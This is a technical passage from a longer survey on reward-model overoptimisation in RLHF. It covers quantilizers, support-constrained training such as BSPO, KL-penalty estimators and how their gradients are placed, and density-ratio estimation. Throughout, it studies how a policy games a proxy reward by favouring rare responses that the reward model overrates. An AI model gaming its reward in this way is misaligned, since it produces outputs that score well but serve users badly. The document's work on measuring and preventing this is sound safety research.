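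For a language model, the natural base distribution is the reference model, and an action is a whole response. Responses in the top fraction become 1/q times as probable, apart from one on the boundary, which gets whatever probability remains. Every response therefore satisfies

π(y) ≤ π_ref(y) / q

Suppose the proxy sometimes overrates a response but never underrates one, and call the excess the hidden loss. If its average under the reference model is k, then

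mean hidden loss under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · mean hidden loss under the reference model = k/q

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore has an average hidden loss at most ten times the reference model's, however rare or extreme the errors are. A developer can rely on this bound without measuring k.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's proof that no other strategy offers a better guarantee. If a strategy makes some response t times as probable as before, all the hidden loss might fall on that response, making the average loss t · k. A strategy must therefore limit its largest density ratio to limit its worst case. Among strategies with the same limit, the quantilizer earns the most proxy reward because it raises the probability of the best-scoring responses as far as the limit allows.

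In the three-response example, the proxy overrates the garbled string by 15 points, so k is 0.0001 · 15 = 0.0015.

| q | Ordinary | Better | Garbled | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | Limit on hidden loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.099 | 0.0015 |
| 0.5 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 0.02% | 0.20 | 0.199 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 1.01 | 0.994 | 0.015 |
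| 0.01 | 0% | 99.0% | 1.0% | 1.09 | 0.940 | 0.15 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 90.0% | 10.0% | 1.90 | 0.400 | 1.5 |
| 0.0001 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10 | −5 | 15 |

At q = 0.1 the true reward is 0.994 out of a maximum of 1. The limit on hidden loss equals the actual loss in every row, because the only overrated response is always at the cap. The change-of-measure bound for the same policy is about 0.47 points, over 30 times the actual error. That bound uses the reward model's root-mean-square error, and a rare, large mistake raises this far more than it raises the average error.

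The cap also blocks the policies that Kwa and colleagues constructed to defeat the KL penalty. In the example with a tail of 1/t³, the policy with a threshold of 1,000 makes its highest-scoring responses 10 million times as probable as before. A chi-squared penalty stops such policies only if the reward has finite variance, while a ratio cap stops them as long as the mean is finite.

Best-of-n sampling also limits the density ratio to at most n. But in the three-response example, best-of-10 had a mean proxy reward of only 0.66, compared with 1.01 for the quantilizer with the same cap. A developer could approximate that quantilizer by sampling 1,000 responses and choosing one at random from the 100 with the highest proxy rewards.

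### The cost of a ratio cap

A cap limits good responses as much as bad ones. If the better answer had a reference probability of 0.001, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could give it at most 1% of the time. Giving it 99% of the time would require q of about 0.001, which would raise the limit on hidden loss a hundredfold.

The cap also has to apply to the whole response. If the policy chose each token separately with q = 0.5, a 20-token response could become about a million (2²⁰) times as probable. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

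The assumption that the proxy never underrates a response matters because underrating can hide overrating in the average. Carey shows that if k measures the average net error and the proxy can underrate a response by up to c points, the guarantee weakens by c · (1 − q)/q, or 9c at q = 0.1. If underrating has no limit, only imitation (q = 1) has any guarantee. If underrating has no limit but overrating does, either imitation or full optimisation has the best guarantee. These results concern the worst case, so a quantilizer can still do well where it has no guarantee.

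Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the agent's explicit reward differed from the designer's goal. He trained networks to imitate the top-scoring fraction q of human demonstrations. The quantilizers did better than reinforcement learning on the explicit reward in all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in a task about hopping forward, and only at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, driving up a hill and playing video pinball. Pinball was the only task in which the theorem's assumption held, so the guarantee did not predict where quantilizers would help. One reason may be that the networks only approximate the ideal quantilizer and learn from a few hundred or a few thousand demonstrations.

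An agent can penalise improbable actions without capping the ratio by maximising a mixture of proxy reward and log-probability under the base distribution. *when to use quantilization* points out that such agents tend to settle on one action, and that their hidden loss has no limit if the range of actions is continuous. In the three-response example, an agent that maximises r(y) + κ · log π_ref(y) with weight κ always writes the garbled string when κ is below about 1.10 and the ordinary answer when κ is above that. It never chooses the better answer. The KL penalty avoids this abrupt switch because it includes the policy's own log-probability, which spreads the optimum over several responses.

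### Support constraints in offline reinforcement learning

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent cannot try actions, so it estimates their value from past records and prefers those with high estimates. *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the estimates for actions outside the data can be far too high, so the agent may choose those actions. Similarly, an overoptimised language model favours outputs outside its reward model's training data that the reward model scores too highly.

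*Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019) proposed an early remedy that allows the agent an action only if the behaviour policy (whatever produced the data) took it with a probability above a threshold. The agent can assign any probabilities to the allowed actions. Suppose doctors gave a group of patients drug A 95% of the time and drug B 5% of the time, and never gave drug C. A penalty on distance from the doctors' behaviour would discourage a policy from always giving drug B, even if the records showed that it worked better. A support constraint with a threshold below 5% would allow this and prohibit only drug C.

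*Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares density, support and sample constraints. Support constraints relax density constraints, while sample constraints allow only actions that appear in the dataset. The paper describes the support constraint as generally considered the least restrictive, since nobody can reliably assess actions outside the support. In RLHF, the KL penalty resembles a density constraint, and a rule that accepts only labelled responses would be a sample constraint.

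A support constraint can also be a fixed penalty. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies one outside the support and none inside it. In the three-response example, the penalty must lower the garbled string's proxy reward by more than 9 points for the better answer to score higher. Replacing the string's score with a low fixed value would work no matter how much the reward model overrated it.

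Errors can build up even under a strict constraint. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that errors in a policy's performance can grow with the square of the number of steps, so small departures from the data at each step can lead the policy far away. Constraints therefore have to be strong, which limits how much the policy can improve. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) bounds the error in the estimated value of policies that spend little total time on low-density actions. Over a 500-token response, even a small chance of an unsupported token at each step adds up.

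A support cut-off does not provide the quantilizer's guarantee. With a threshold of 0.0001, the policy can make a single token up to 10,000 times as probable as it is in the reward data, and two such tokens could make a response up to 100 million times as probable. The reward model can then have a low average error on its training data but a high error on the policy's responses. A cut-off works only if the reward model is reasonably accurate on all the text the cut-off allows, including uncommon text.

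### A good and a bad threshold

Suppose each of the three responses is a single token and has the same probability in the reward training data as under the reference model. The policy may choose any response above the threshold, and it maximises the proxy reward with no other penalty.

| Threshold | Allowed responses | Policy's choice | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All three | Garbled | 10 | −5 |
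| 0.001 | Ordinary, better | Better | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | Ordinary | Ordinary | 0 | 0 |

The threshold of 0.001 gives the best possible result. The threshold of 0.2 excludes the better answer, so the policy's true reward is 0, slightly below the untrained reference model's 0.099. Any threshold from 0.0001 to just under 0.0999 would work, but this range is wide only because the good and bad rare responses in the example have very different probabilities. The developer also can't see the true rewards, and without them 0.2 would look just as reasonable in the table.

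With real text, a threshold on each token is much weaker than the same threshold on the whole response. If the garbled string were ten tokens long and each token had a probability of about 0.4, the whole string would still have a probability of 0.0001, but every token would pass even the threshold of 0.2.

### Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization

Dai and colleagues applied the support constraint to RLHF in Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO). The language model is the agent, each token is an action, and the state, s, is the prompt plus the tokens so far. The reward model's training data take the place of the offline dataset. The policy can generate new responses during training and get a score for each one, which an agent in offline reinforcement learning cannot do, but the model that scores them was trained only on the old data.

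The method first needs an estimate of b, the next-token distribution of the reward training data. Developers usually build a reward model by replacing a language model's output layer, or head, with one that produces a score. Dai and colleagues keep the original head and add the scoring head beside it. One network, which they call ScoreLM, then gives both a score and a probability for every possible next token. Its training loss has two parts:

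loss = −mean log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) − α · mean log b(a | s)

The left term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss on preference pairs. The right term, weighted by α = 0.01, trains the language-model head to predict the tokens in the preference data. The extra head barely changed the model's accuracy in ranking held-out pairs, and it adds little computation because both heads share the same network.

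The next step changes how training values tokens. For a given policy, Q(s, a) is the total reward it can expect after writing token a in state s. Reinforcement learning can compute Q with the Bellman operator, a rule that repeatedly replaces each estimate with the immediate reward plus the average estimate for the next token. The modified operator is

new Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · mean Q(s′, a′), if b(a | s) > 0

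new Q(s, a) = Q_min, otherwise

Here s′ is the text after adding a, the policy chooses the next token a′, and γ is a discount factor just below 1. Q_min = r_min/(1 − γ) is the lowest value any policy could receive, where r_min is the lowest possible reward per step.

The floor also lowers the value of supported tokens that often lead to unsupported text. Suppose that after some supported token, the policy writes a supported continuation worth 4 points 80% of the time and an unsupported one that the reward model would score at 10 the other 20%. Ignoring the discount, the supported token's ordinary value is 0.8 · 4 + 0.2 · 10 = 5.2. Replacing the 10 with the floor of −15 lowers it to 0.8 · 4 − 0.2 · 15 = 0.2. Once the policy stops writing the unsupported continuation, both methods give the supported token a value of 4.

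### What the theorems prove

Dai and colleagues prove that applying the modified operator repeatedly converges to the same set of values from any starting estimates, because if two sets of estimates differ by at most d anywhere, they differ by at most γ · d after one application. In the final set, unsupported tokens have the value Q_min, and supported tokens have a value between Q_min and their ordinary value.

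They then consider a policy that chooses the token with the highest value in each state. This policy uses only supported tokens, so supported tokens have their ordinary values under it, as in the example above. Repeating the procedure improves the policy until it is the best supported policy.

"Best" here means having the highest proxy reward. Under the theorem, the policy can still converge to a supported response that the reward model overrates. The proxy disagreed with the gold model on about a quarter of the supported pairs.

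The proofs also assume that b and the values are exact and that each update finds the best token in every state. The convergence proof assumes that the policy reaches every state with positive probability. But a policy that always chooses the highest-valued token writes only one response for each prompt, so it reaches very few states. To repair this step, the policy would have to keep exploring, or the updates would have to cover states it doesn't visit.

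### How the implementation differs

A softmax never makes b exactly zero, so Dai and colleagues replace zero in the operator with their threshold of 0.0001. The proofs work for any fixed set of allowed tokens with at least one token per state, so the threshold itself barely affects them. But the allowed set now depends on an estimate of b, so an error in that estimate can allow a bad token or exclude a good one.

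The implementation estimates the value of a state, V(s), instead of the value of each token. This is simpler because adding a token to a text always produces the same new state. A second network, the critic, learns these values during PPO. Its training target for each state is:

- the reward plus γ times the next state's value, if the latest token had b above 0.0001;
- −15, if it did not.

PPO then raises or lowers each token's probability according to its advantage, which estimates how much better the outcome was than the critic expected before the token. Because PPO makes small, clipped updates and the policy is a softmax, unsupported tokens always keep some probability. The published algorithm also keeps a KL penalty in the reward, which pulls the policy towards its starting point. The theorems describe the cut-off without this penalty.

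The advantage estimate weakens the floor in a less obvious way. It blends the critic's value immediately after a token with later values and the final reward, and a decay factor g sets the balance. Suppose the critic expected 2 points, the policy then writes one unsupported token and continues with supported text, and the later values and final reward are all 10. Ignoring the discount and the KL penalty, the advantage is

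(1 − g) · (−15) + g · 10 − 2

With g = 0 this is −17, as intended. With g = 0.95, a common choice in PPO, it is +6.75, so training makes the unsupported token more probable. Dai and colleagues do not list the decay factor in their table of settings. In practice, the critic may learn low values for the states that follow, since one network predicts them all, which would strengthen the penalty. The floor does seem to work in their measurements, but testing it at several decay factors would show how much it depends on this setting.

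### Results with a gold model

Dai and colleagues used their 8-billion-parameter gold model to relabel 30,000 preference pairs. They trained proxies with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on the new labels. The policy started as Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, and they compared BSPO with five other methods:

- PPO without a KL penalty.
- PPO with a KL penalty.
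- Constrained PPO, which tries to hold the proxy reward at the level where the gold reward peaked in earlier runs.
- The lowest score from an ensemble of four reward models.
- The average score from the same ensemble, minus a multiple of the variance.

Under BSPO, the proxy and gold rewards both rose throughout training for all three proxy sizes, and the gold reward was the highest of any method. Most of the other methods overoptimised. The four reward models in the ensemble differed only in their random seeds, so they could all overrate the same unfamiliar response. Constrained PPO kept the proxy reward near its target, but the gold reward continued to change. The same proxy reward can therefore correspond to different gold rewards, so limiting the proxy reward alone is not enough to prevent overoptimisation.

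The researchers also counted unsupported tokens. The average number per response rose sharply under the older methods as overoptimisation set in, but stayed low under BSPO. This shows that the cut-off changed the policy's behaviour as intended. It is weaker evidence about the cause of overoptimisation, because BSPO directly penalises the tokens being counted, and the penalty and the count use the same estimate of b. BSPO's answers were also shorter than plain PPO's, so the proportion of tokens that were unsupported would be a fairer comparison than the number per response.

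In another test, the researchers compared BSPO with KL penalties of several strengths. BSPO reached a larger KL divergence from the initial policy without a fall in gold reward, whereas the KL-penalised policies began to overoptimise at smaller divergences. This is good evidence that distance from the initial model is a poor guide to where a reward model stops being reliable, which is the main argument for a support cut-off.

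BSPO also avoided a fall in gold reward when 15% of the proxy's training labels were wrong, although every method ended with a lower gold reward than with clean labels. The researchers repeated the comparison on AlpacaFarm, a smaller preference dataset, with 20,000 relabelled pairs. The proxy was less accurate there, and both plain PPO and the worst-case ensemble overoptimised sooner, but BSPO kept improving.

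### The threshold and the floor

The results were not very sensitive to the threshold, and values from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ worked well. However, this range comes from a single experimental setup, and a different tokeniser or reward dataset might require different values.

The floor mattered even less. The lowest reward in this setup was −10, and floors of −10, −15, −20 and −25 all produced similar training curves. This fits the theory, in which the floor only has to be low enough for the policy to learn to avoid unsupported tokens, and lowering it further changes nothing. The threshold therefore needs more careful tuning than the floor. With a KL or chi-squared penalty, by contrast, the coefficient determines how strongly the penalty affects every response.

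### A test judged by GPT-4o

A gold model may share the proxy's mistakes, so Dai and colleagues also ran a test without one. They trained a reward model with 7 billion parameters directly on the preferences in UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and used it to train policies with three methods. GPT-4o then compared their answers with those of the initial model. The win rates were:

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
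|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Worst-case ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

At step 158, BSPO also won 63.1% of its direct comparisons with plain PPO and about 57% of those with the ensemble.

The published win rates give little support to the researchers' description of PPO's decline as severe. Most of the rates are multiples of 1/504, which suggests 252 test prompts with ties counted as half a win. The standard error of each rate would then be about 3 percentage points. PPO's 46.8% is within ordinary sampling error of 50%, while BSPO's 61.5% is well above it. The test is therefore stronger evidence that BSPO improved the model than that PPO damaged it. GPT-4o is also only a substitute for human judges, and the researchers call for further tests in real-world settings.

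They also compared BSPO with DPO, which won 65.9% of its comparisons with Alpaca-7B but only 26.3% of those with BSPO. These figures probably come from a different setup than the GPT-4o test, in which BSPO beat Alpaca-7B only 61.5% of the time. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the cut-off, because BSPO, unlike DPO, can explore new responses during training.

### Later work

The evidence for BSPO above comes from the team that developed it, so independent tests with larger models would be valuable. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites BSPO among several methods that keep a policy near supported behaviour, and warns that restrictive regions and pessimistic penalties can make training too cautious. In the paper's benchmark, standard distributionally robust optimisation, which trains against the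 worst plausible reward error, reached a lower peak gold reward than plain PPO. A support cut-off is a different method, but it could fail in the same way, as the threshold of 0.2 in the three-response example shows.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model as the policy changes, instead of confining the policy. It reuses the existing preference data and gives more weight to responses that the current policy is more likely to write. In its experiments, this method reached a higher final reward than standard PPO without new labels. However, reweighting can only use responses that are already labelled. If the 600 labelled responses in the three-response example did not include the garbled string, no choice of weights would reveal that the reward model overrates it, while a cut-off at 0.001 would exclude it without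 a label.

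## Estimating the density ratio

The KL and chi-squared penalties both depend on w, the density ratio between the policy and the reference model. This ratio is easy to calculate for language models because log w is a sum of differences between the two models' token log-probabilities, as in Lambert's code. The result for a single response is exact apart from rounding.

The KL divergence is harder to calculate because it averages log w over every response the policy might write. Training software therefore estimates it by averaging log w over a sampled batch of responses. This estimate is unbiased but can be very noisy.

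Suppose the policy in the three-response example writes the garbled string 1% of the time and otherwise follows the reference model. The log-ratio is log 100 ≈ 4.6 for the garbled string and about −0.01 for the other two responses, and the KL divergence is 0.036 nats. A batch of 64 responses has a 53% chance of containing no garbled string. The average log-ratio, which is the estimate of the KL divergence, is then −0.01, even though a KL divergence can't be negative. If the string appears once, the estimate is 0.062. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true value would take about 16,000 responses.

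The estimate is noisy even without such rare strings. The expected value of 1/w under the policy is always 1, because multiplying each π by π_ref/π leaves the reference probabilities, which sum to one. If log w is roughly normal with mean K, its standard deviation must then be √(2K). With 64 responses, the standard error is about 0.56 nats when the true divergence is 10 and 0.056 when it is 0.1, so the relative error is largest when the policy has barely moved.

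*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) reduces the noise with Rao–Blackwellization. At each position in a sampled response, this method calculates the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, instead of using only the log-ratio of the token that the policy drew. If each of the three responses were a single token, one sample would give exactly 0.036. For longer text, some noise remains because the result still depends on which partial responses the policy sampled. The method also needs both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every step, which takes a lot of memory.

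### Three estimators from one sample

Most software uses one of three simple formulas, usually called k1, k2 and k3, and applies it to each token or to the whole response.

| Estimator | Formula | w = 5,000 | w = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | log w | 8.5 | −4.6 |
| k2 | ½ (log w)² | 36.3 | 10.6 |
| k3 | 1/w − 1 + log w | 7.5 | 94.4 |

k1 is the plain log-ratio. Its average is exactly the KL divergence, but single values can be negative.

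Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, recommended k2 as a low-variance but biased estimator, then showed how to remove the bias. k2 is never negative, and its average is close to the KL divergence when the two models are close. k3 adds 1/w − 1 to k1, and is unbiased because this extra term averages zero over the policy's samples. k3 is also never negative, because log w is at least 1 − 1/w. When w is near 1, the extra term cancels most of the variation in k1.

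These advantages can disappear when the models differ a lot. The table below gives the mean and standard deviation of a single sample for two policies. One raises the garbled string's probability to 1%, as before. The other cuts the better answer's probability from 9.99% to 0.001% and scales up the probabilities of the other two responses to compensate.

| Policy | True KL | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
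| Garbled string at 1% | 0.036 | 0.036 ± 0.46 | 0.106 ± 1.06 | 0.036 ± 0.36 |
| Better answer at 0.001% | 0.105 | 0.105 ± 0.03 | 0.006 ± 0.13 | 0.105 ± 32 |

k3 is slightly less noisy than k1 for the first policy and about a thousand times noisier for the second. Under the second policy, nearly every sample gives a k3 of 0.005, about 95% too low. The average is right only because one response in 100,000 contributes a value of almost 10,000. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, therefore reject the claim that k3 is strictly better than k1. They note that its variance can be infinite when the tails of the two distributions differ enough.

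Another way to avoid negative values is to replace them with zero. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) describes this practice in the AlpacaFarm software and notes that it reduces variance but adds bias. The bias can be large. If the log-ratio of each token is normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, the true divergence is 0.005 nats per token, but the average after setting negative values to zero is about 0.042. This method does remove the bonus that worried Zhai and colleagues, which rewards responses that have become rarer.

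### Why the gradient can be wrong

Training follows the gradient of the KL divergence, so an accurate value is not enough. The average of an estimator k changes with the policy's weights for two reasons: the value of k changes for each response, and the policy samples some responses more often and others less. The gradient therefore has two parts:

∇(mean of k) = mean of ∇k + mean of k · ∇log π(y)

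Here ∇log π(y) is the direction in which to change the weights to make response y more probable.

Most implementations compute only one of the two parts. If the penalty is in the reward, they treat k as a fixed number and compute the right-hand part. If it is in the loss, they differentiate k for the sampled responses and compute the left-hand part, because automatic differentiation can't pass through the sampling step.

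Each choice multiplies ∇log π(y) by a different coefficient. The penalty pushes the response's probability down when the coefficient is positive and up when it is negative. The correct coefficient for the KL penalty is log w.

| Estimator and placement | Coefficient | w = 5,000 | w = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | log w | 8.5 | −4.6 |
| k1 in the loss | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| k2 in the loss | log w | 8.5 | −4.6 |
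| k3 in the loss | 1 − 1/w | 0.9998 | −99 |
| k3 in the reward | 1/w − 1 + log w | 7.5 | 94.4 |

k1 in the loss has no useful effect. The reference model's probability is a constant, so it vanishes when the software differentiates. What remains is the average of ∇log π(y), which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. The term therefore adds noise to the gradient but never pulls the policy towards the reference model. k2 has the opposite combination of properties. Its value is biased, but Liu and colleagues prove that using it in the loss gives the same average gradient as using k1 in the reward, as long as the samples come from the current policy.

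k3 in the loss is the version used by GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Its coefficient never exceeds 1, however much more probable the policy has made a response. That is a serious weakness against overrated rare responses. The average gradient is that of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the policy, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' KL runs.

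k3 in the reward is worse. Suppose the policy now writes some response a hundred times less often than the reference model does. The correct penalty would give it a bonus of 4.6β for writing that response, to bring the probability back up. k3 instead deducts 94.4β, so the response becomes rarer still, and the next deduction is larger. On average, this gradient is the correct one minus the gradient of the divergence in the opposite direction, so training is partly rewarded for abandoning the reference model's usual responses.

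### Tests of the placement

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) first checked the mathematics on a binary-sequence model small enough for them to calculate the true gradient. In 200 trials of 1,000 sequences each, only k1 in the reward had consistently low bias, and k3 in the reward had the highest bias.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. A program compared each final answer with the correct one to determine the reward. The results broadly matched the theory:

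- **k1 in the loss** made some runs of both models unstable. Llama was more affected, with trouble at every β except 0.1.
- **k3 in the reward** led to partial or complete collapse at every β.
- **k3 in the loss** trained stably.
- **k1 in the reward** also trained stably and gave the best final models.

At β = 0.05, Qwen scored on average 6.2% higher in relative terms on mathematics tests with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss, and 19.1% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the gains were 15.9% in mathematics and 3.7% in the sciences.

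A further test put the estimator in both the reward and the loss, which supplies both parts of the gradient and so is correct for any unbiased estimator. With β = 0.1 and 150 training steps, every version with a correct gradient beat k3 in the loss alone. k3 in both places did best on the science questions, and k1 in the reward did best in mathematics. This is evidence that the placement causes the problem, since the same k3 formula did better once its gradient was correct.

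The comparisons at a fixed β don't show how much of the gain comes from correcting the bias. The two forms of the penalty can differ in strength at the same β, and both gave better scores at lower values of β, so one form might have done better only because it restrained the policy less. Shah and colleagues looked for an explanation in the trained policies' divergence and entropy (the variety of their outputs) but did not find one.

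The experiments also provide little evidence about overoptimisation, because the reward came from a check against a known answer, not from a reward model. In a separate test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, training without a KL penalty did best. A penalty helps less when the reward is nearly always right, so the stable methods still need to be compared on a flawed reward model.

Liu and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on about 7,300 mathematics prompts with β = 0.5. With k1 in the loss, the training curves were almost indistinguishable from those without a penalty. This agrees with the theory, but Shah and colleagues saw instability with k1 in the loss. The k1 term adds noise in both cases, and the model and settings probably determine whether that noise disrupts training. Liu and colleagues also compared k2 and k3 in the loss. Both limited the policy's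 drift, but k2 kept it closer to the reference model and gave less variable rewards, as its larger coefficient for high ratios would suggest.

### Old samples and mismatched software

These gradient results all assume that the current policy generated the responses. In large training runs, some machines often generate text while others update the weights, so the responses come from a policy that is several updates old. The usual correction multiplies each term by an importance weight, which is the current policy's probability divided by the old policy's.

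When the penalty is in the reward, PPO applies this correction automatically because it already weights the rewards. A separate penalty in the loss needs its own correction, which Liu and colleagues say implementations commonly omit. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines which weighting each form of the penalty needs. One solution is to multiply each token's k1 or k3 by its importance weight and differentiate the product. Differentiating the weight supplies a part of the gradient that the loss would otherwise miss, and this part is needed even when the samples are fresh and the weight equals 1.

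This solution gives the right gradient for the divergence at each token, but leaves out the effect of an early token on the text after it. Including that effect requires the importance weight of the whole response, which is a product of per-token ratios and becomes very noisy for long responses.

Shah and colleagues also tested the four combinations with old samples. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on arithmetic puzzles with β = 0.005, at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, which set how many updates the samples may lag behind. Training was unstable without a penalty, with k1 in the loss, and with k3 in the reward. It remained stable with the other two combinations. A KL penalty can therefore be useful in asynchronous training even when the reward doesn't need protection from exploitation.

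A similar error can occur when the weights are identical. Developers often generate text with a fast inference program such as vLLM and calculate gradients with different software. Differences in rounding or in the order of operations can give the same token slightly different probabilities. If μ is the distribution that actually produced the samples, the average of k1 becomes

mean of log(π/π_ref) under μ = KL(μ ‖ π_ref) − KL(μ ‖ π)

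This can be negative even with unlimited samples. k3 has an additional problem because 1/w − 1 no longer averages to zero. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 is unbiased only if the tokens came from the distribution whose probabilities the software uses. Otherwise, its average estimates neither direction of the KL divergence.

As an extreme example, suppose that at every step the sampler and the reference model give one token a probability of 0.0001, while the training software gives it 0.000001. Over 500 tokens, the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, calculated with the training software's probabilities for the policy, is about 0.05 nats. The average k1 would be −0.18, and the average k3 would be 4.7. Real rounding errors are usually much smaller, but k3 is clearly more sensitive to tokens whose probability the training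 software underestimates.

Sampling settings can cause a larger mismatch than rounding. If the sampler uses a temperature of 1.2, or never draws tokens from the low-probability tail, the training software must apply the same rule before it calculates probabilities. Otherwise it measures the divergence of a different policy from the one that generated the text.

### Learning the ratio with a discriminator

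Token probabilities are sometimes unavailable. The reward training data may contain answers from human writers and several older models, with no record of their probabilities. Dai and colleagues addressed this by fitting a language-model head to the data. For agents that take many steps, the relevant ratio is between occupancy measures rather than token probabilities, and occupancy measures have no simple formula.

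A discriminator can estimate the ratio from samples alone. It is a network that learns to tell the policy's samples from samples of a base distribution, such as the reward data or the base policy's behaviour. For each sample y, it outputs a number d(y), and training minimises

mean of log(1 + e⁻ᵈ) over policy samples + mean of log(1 + eᵈ) over base samples

Let P(y) and B(y) be the probabilities of y under the policy and the base distribution. The part of the loss that involves y is

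P(y) · log(1 + e⁻ᵈ) + B(y) · log(1 + eᵈ)

Its derivative with respect to d is ( B(y) · eᵈ − P(y) ) / (1 + eᵈ). Setting this to zero gives

d(y) = log( P(y)/B(y) )

The ideal discriminator outputs the log-ratio, even though its training data contains no probabilities. For example, if a sample is four times as common under the policy as under the base distribution, the ideal discriminator gives it an 80% chance of coming from the policy, and d = log 4 ≈ 1.4.

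Laidlaw and colleagues use this output to penalise the square root of the chi-squared divergence. The adjusted reward is

R′ = proxy reward − ( λ/√χ̂² ) · eᵈ, where χ̂² = mean of (eᵈ − 1) over policy samples

The factor in front follows from the chain rule. The derivative of √χ² is the derivative of χ² divided by 2√χ². The derivative of χ² with respect to a sample's probability is twice that sample's density ratio, so the twos cancel, leaving the density ratio divided by √χ².

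For the best policy in the three-response example, with the λ recommended in their theorem, the deduction is about 0.4 points for the better answer and 9.4 for the garbled string. Both then have an adjusted reward of about 0.6, so shifting probability between them would not improve the policy.

Because the ratio changes as the policy learns, Laidlaw and colleagues alternate between updating the discriminator and updating the policy with PPO. They used this method only for their simulated agents.

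Errors in estimating d matter more for a chi-squared penalty than for a KL penalty. An error of 1 in d changes a KL deduction by β points but multiplies a chi-squared deduction by 2.7. Early in training, the policy and the base distribution are nearly identical, so the estimate χ̂² is close to zero and a small error can make it negative. An implementation therefore needs a lower limit on χ̂² before it takes the square root.

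### When the two sets of samples barely overlap

A discriminator learns a ratio from samples that could have come from either source. If the policy always writes the garbled string, the true ratio for that string is 10,000. Suppose the discriminator trains on 10,000 responses from each source. All the policy's responses are the garbled string, while the base sample contains it once on average. If the base sample contains it exactly once, the best value of d for the string is log 10,000, which is correct. But there is a 37% chance that the base sample doesn't contain it at all. The loss then keeps falling as d rises, so no finite value is best.

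The value of d then depends on when training stops and how the network is regularised. In any case, the loss gives very little information about large ratios. For a policy sample, raising d from 10 to 20 lowers the loss by less than 0.00005 but multiplies the chi-squared deduction by 22,000. A discriminator can therefore classify samples almost perfectly and still give useless ratios.

In their survey, Chen and colleagues call this lack of overlap a density chasm. They write that a ratio model extrapolates instead of estimating where there are no data from the base distribution. They add that the exponential of a discriminator's output needs separate calibration checks before anyone treats it as a ratio.

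The problem is common with long responses. If log w is roughly normal, as in the earlier calculation, about 1.3% of the policy's responses are more probable under the reference model than under the policy when the KL divergence is 10 nats. At 50 nats, about 3 in 10 million are. The two groups would then be completely separate in a discriminator's training set of thousands of responses, even though the two language models' probabilities would still give each ratio exactly. Calculating the ratio directly is therefore almost always better when both sets of probabilities are available and refer to the right distributions.

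The survey describes a remedy called telescoping, which inserts intermediate distributions and multiplies the ratios between neighbours. A ratio of 10,000 could become four ratios of 10, each much easier to learn. If the base policy is the starting model, saved checkpoints from the training run could serve as the intermediate distributions. But errors in the log-ratios add up. If each of the four is too high by 0.2, the final ratio is too high by a factor of 2.2.

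### Effective sample size

Density ratios also let developers use old responses to estimate how a new policy would perform. They weight each old response by w and take the average, as in the change-of-measure argument. If a few responses have most of the weight, the average is no more reliable than one based on a much smaller sample. A common measure of this is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

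The effective sample size equals the number of responses, n, when all the weights are equal, and 1 when a single response has all the weight. For large samples it approaches n/C², where C is the coverage coefficient. In the three-response example, 600 reference responses give an effective sample size of about 60 for evaluating a policy that always gives the better answer. For the KL-penalised policy at β = 1, n/C² is 0.14, so 600 responses are far too few for a useful estimate.

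Chen and colleagues explain that the effective sample size falls quickly as sequences get longer. If the squared density ratio averages 1.01 per token, 600 responses of 500 tokens have an effective sample size of about 4. They also cite results showing that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the KL divergence. At 10 nats, the exponential factor e¹⁰ is about 22,000.

The formula can greatly overstate the effective sample size when the sample misses responses that the policy often writes. Suppose the 600 responses consist of 540 ordinary answers, 60 better ones and no garbled string. For the KL-penalised policy at β = 1, the weights are 0.30 for each ordinary answer and 0.81 for each better one. The formula then gives an effective sample size of about 500 out of 600, even though the policy writes the missing string 65% of the time.

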